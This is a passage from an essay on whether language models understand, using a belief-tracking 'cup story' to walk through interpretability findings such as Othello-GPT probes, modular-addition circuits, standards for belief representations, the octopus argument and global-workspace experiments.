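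Conceptual understanding means the model has a feature, usually a direction in its activations, that connects different descriptions of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. It also affected the output. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

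For the cup story, the relevant concept is belief. The router for beliefs also worked with other verbs, and models failed at questions about beliefs without it, which is evidence that the representation covers different wordings and that the model uses it. Whether the representation is specific to belief is less clear, because related experiments found much the same mechanism for hypothetical situations and the past. The model may have a broader concept of situations that differ from the present facts.

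State-of-the-world understanding means that the model connects features into facts and, in its dynamic form, updates those facts as things change. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A single move can turn over many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a square. The model chose legal moves even in games whose opening the researchers had left out of its training data.

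Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could identify the state of all 64 squares almost perfectly, provided the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The model thus represents the board relative to whoever is about to move, much as models represent a dialogue relative to whoever is speaking. When researchers changed the internal representation of a disc, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, though they didn't test whether the model uses this arrangement.

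In the cup story, the equivalent of the board would be a record of the cup's colour and what each person thinks it is, updated after each sentence. Steele, Wen and Han instead describe the model as retrieving this information from the earlier text when it is needed to answer a question. On present evidence, the cup story meets this tier if assembling the right facts on demand is enough, but not if the model must keep a record up to date. Beckmann and Queloz's definition seems closer to the stricter reading, which would exclude retrieval on demand even though it produces equally good answers.

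At the top is principled understanding, which a model has when it replaces a collection of memorised cases with a procedure that covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the new ones right too. By then it was treating each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers meant adding angles. Leaving out constant factors, it scored each possible answer c to the problem a + b with

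score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The cosine is largest when c is the correct remainder. A single cosine barely distinguishes that remainder from its neighbours, so the model added five cosines with different frequencies k, whose peaks coincide only at the correct remainder.

The corresponding principle for Carol is that people keep believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B's answer almost always followed whom Carol saw, whichever colours and names the story used, which looks like a general procedure. But the stories use only a few sentence patterns, and nobody has traced the procedure from beginning to end in that model, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

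Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, a procedure that a model acquired in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to work out a new principle while solving a problem. Researchers could test for fluid understanding by setting the cup story in a village where people forget at sunset everything they saw that day, and showing the model a few examples without stating the rule.

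A model can also have a good procedure and still get the answer wrong, because it runs many mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of the sum with separate mechanisms for its last digits. In tests of logical inference, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content's plausibility sometimes overrode it. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the cup story depended on the order of events, possibly because a tendency to repeat the last colour similarly competes with a better method. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models understand some things, but that good answers alone don't justify trusting a model as much as we would trust a person who gave the same answers.

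### When an internal state counts as a belief

A model that understands Carol should itself believe that she thinks the cup is blue. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out when an internal state would count as such a belief. They look for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that the model uses to produce its output. The value slot holds a colour, so it could be at most part of such a mechanism. The probes of Zhu and colleagues, which read whether Noor would accept a statement about the milk, are closer to this standard, although they concern Noor's verdict instead of the model's.

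Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. The 7B models' answers about Carol are accurate, which is a good sign, but many other properties correlate with truth in any set of test questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

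Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If the model gives a probability to "Carol thinks the cup is blue", it should give the remaining probability to the negation:

P(X) + P(not X) = 1

A model that understands a claim should also treat different wordings of it alike and handle combinations such as "Carol thinks the cup is blue and Ben painted it red". The colour experiments provide little evidence about either ability, because the models only had to supply a colour.

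A state is uniform if researchers can read it the same way whatever the subject. The value slot did well when the researchers used materials instead of colours. The pointer that Prakash and colleagues found did worse, since it occupied different subspaces in two sets of stories. Herrmann and Levinstein specify that a direction isn't uniform if its sign flips from one subject to another. The factuality direction in Gemma fails that standard after the conversation about chakras, because it reversed for questions about chakras but not for general science. This reversal also makes it more pressing to ask whether beliefs must be stable over time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this open, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

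To meet their condition of use, a state has to affect the model's answers as a belief would, which is more demanding than showing that an intervention changes an answer. In their example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers make it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should recommend the newspaper, which is a sensible choice for someone who believes umbrellas don't keep people dry.

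A similar test for the cup would involve making the model represent Carol as thinking the cup is red, then asking it which paint she would fetch to cover a scratch. The closest existing result isn't encouraging. In Qwen2.5-3B, the subspace that controlled the reported colour had no effect on who received the object, though the texts used there didn't describe anyone's beliefs.

On this evidence, the state behind the answer about Carol has some of the properties of a belief, but the most important tests of coherence and use have not yet been done. Steele, Wen and Han take no position on whether their findings meet the four conditions.

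### Form without meaning

The accounts so far treat a model's internal organisation as relevant to whether it understands. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no organisation a model learns from text alone could be enough for understanding. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which links form to something outside language, above all to what a speaker intends to communicate. Language models are trained to predict form from form, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) quotes Bender and Koller as saying that this "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

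Bender and Koller support the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and answers one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never encountered coconuts or catapults and, according to Bender and Koller, can't understand the message. As summarised in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), their prediction is that more complicated queries will necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding.

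That prediction is the weaker part of the case, because the octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model's training text includes manuals and physics textbooks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) agrees that the octopus lacks crucial information but denies that this makes language models incapable of understanding in general. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that the octopus test has severe drawbacks similar to those of Turing's original test.

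The claim that language models can't understand language even in principle is harder to answer. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* points out that this claim follows directly if meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside language, and a system can only ever deal with language. It doesn't depend on models making mistakes, so better scores can't refute it.

A variant of the cup story gives a strong version of this argument. If we replaced "blue", "red" and "cup" with invented words throughout, a mechanism that matches labels for the first and second colour would probably work just as well, because it doesn't depend on what colours look like. For Beckmann and Queloz, this generality is a sign of principled understanding. A sceptic can reply that the mechanism needs little information about colours, or even about seeing, to find the right word.

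Beckmann and Queloz cite related objections from two more recent sceptics, Mitchell and Kambhampati. In 2025, Mitchell described what models do in terms of "heuristics", and Kambhampati described it in terms of "procedural knowledge". These objections concern how general the models' methods are, so evidence of more general mechanisms would count against them. Such evidence wouldn't count against Bender and Koller's argument, because they could accept every finding about the value slot and still deny that "blue" means anything to the model.

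### What the mechanisms can answer

Evidence about mechanisms does refute the cruder argument that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's training objective doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model may track what Carol saw because this helps it predict the text.

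The reply to Bender and Koller also has to connect the model's internal states to the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses the proposal that internal states can represent things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that statistical regularities in text can implicitly encode such a connection, and extends the argument to images, sound and recordings of brain activity.

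The main direction along which Claude's emotion vectors differ largely matches people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. So the model has learned part of how feelings relate to one another, mostly from what people have written about them.

Such a map doesn't show what its points stand for. If the invented words in the altered cup story were similar to each other in the same way as colours, the similarities still wouldn't show anyone what blue looks like. Beckmann and Queloz draw on an argument by Mollo and Millière that training connects a model's internal states to what they represent. Training selects states for their effects, which gives them functions. A state whose function is to represent something can misrepresent it, which explains how a model could be wrong about Carol. But training on text rewards predicting the right next word, so a sceptic can answer that the function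 of an "afraid" vector is to predict what people write about fear.

Many current models also learn from images, so the argument is weaker for visible things such as cups and colours. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* interprets Bender and Koller as allowing that other kinds of data could make a difference, especially if the octopus could cooperate with the islanders on things they could all access.

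People in a conversation share more than pictures can supply. When Ben says that Carla is going to love the new meeting time, Ana can draw on having waited in an empty room, on working with Carla, and perhaps on what happened the last time someone forgot to tell her. A model has only what somebody recorded, though it may predict Carla's annoyance just as well as Ana does. It would still be missing something if understanding people requires having been in situations like theirs, and swapping activations can't show whether it does.

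The lack of common ground also makes models harder for us to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein note that models don't share our evolutionary or cultural history, so we can't assume the common understanding we rely on when we attribute beliefs to each other.

### Carrying a state forward or looking back

A child who watches the Sally-Anne test has to remember where Sally put the marble, because the scene is over by the time someone asks. A transformer keeps the keys and values it computed for every earlier token and can retrieve them when the question comes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard this as part of a key difference between brains and transformers. Brain activity circulates through loops that sustain information over time, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers.

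They add two qualifications. A transformer's layers run in sequence, so depth can play some of the role that time plays in the brain. And when a model writes an answer, it processes each new word together with everything before it, which creates a loop through the text.

"Re-reading" also only approximately describes what the model does. When someone asks about Carol, the model retrieves what it computed at the sentence about Anna rather than processing that sentence again. It computed this before it reached Ben's sentence, and it can't revise it afterwards. A person who sees Ben repaint the cup can update their memory of it, but in a model the old colour stays and can still affect the answer, as outdated wishes did in Dokme and Heck's hotel dialogues. The original wording, however, stays available to the model as long as it has access to the conversation. A standard model starts each new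 conversation from the same state, with no memory of Carla, whereas her colleagues may well remember next week that she missed the news about the meeting.

How much this matters depends on the level at which we compare computations. A human and a model might both work out who was present and then select what that person last saw, even though they store the information differently. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what it would mean for activity spread across a network to be "the same" as a psychologist's description of human reasoning.

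They also point out that people and models often receive different versions of the test. Children usually watch dolls or puppets, while models read a description, where every sentence seems to be there for a reason. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell what is in the transparent bag, a reader may suspect that she will have to rely on the label, whereas somebody watching the scene would never have considered the smell.

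### Information that a model can report and use

We would normally expect a person who understands Carol's situation to do more than answer one kind of question about it. They should also be able to describe it and use the same knowledge to make predictions and give advice. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that bears on whether models have information they can use this flexibly. Its central idea comes from a neuroscience theory that many specialised processes in the brain share a workspace, and any of them can use the information there.

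The researchers looked for internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. At each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations at token t would affect the final layer at that token and later ones (t′), and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from effects that occur in only one context. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. According to Dehaene and Naccache, it accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in any layer.

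In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it also gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space representations, the model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that require flexible reasoning.

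A similar experiment could show whether Carol's belief is available for general use. Researchers could replace "blue" with "red" in the J-space and ask the model what colour she thinks the cup is, which paint she would fetch, and whether the sight of the cup would surprise her. If the answers changed together, the model would be using one attributed belief for several purposes, as Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires. If only the answer about the cup's colour changed, the model would just have a way of answering that question.

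The study found that after post-training, the Assistant's reactions to a user's message, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the message. The model can therefore have a reaction ready to express before its turn begins, but this doesn't show that it has understood the user correctly.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. The J-space also seems to hold few ideas at once, about six according to Dehaene and Naccache, which might matter in a conversation among several people who each know different things. Their commentary draws on several discussions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the study was still changing, so it is well informed but not an independent replication.

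Even when a model can report what it represents, its account of how it reached a conclusion may be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. A model's explanation of why Carol thinks the cup is blue is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached that conclusion.

Some philosophers call information "access conscious" if it is available for reasoning and report. The term describes what a system can do with information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether this availability involves subjective experience. In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, so for them the result bears directly on consciousness. They still urge caution, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and its sense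 of self differs from ours. A model could meet Beckmann and Queloz's tiers or Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for understanding whether or not it experiences anything, so those accounts don't need to settle this dispute.
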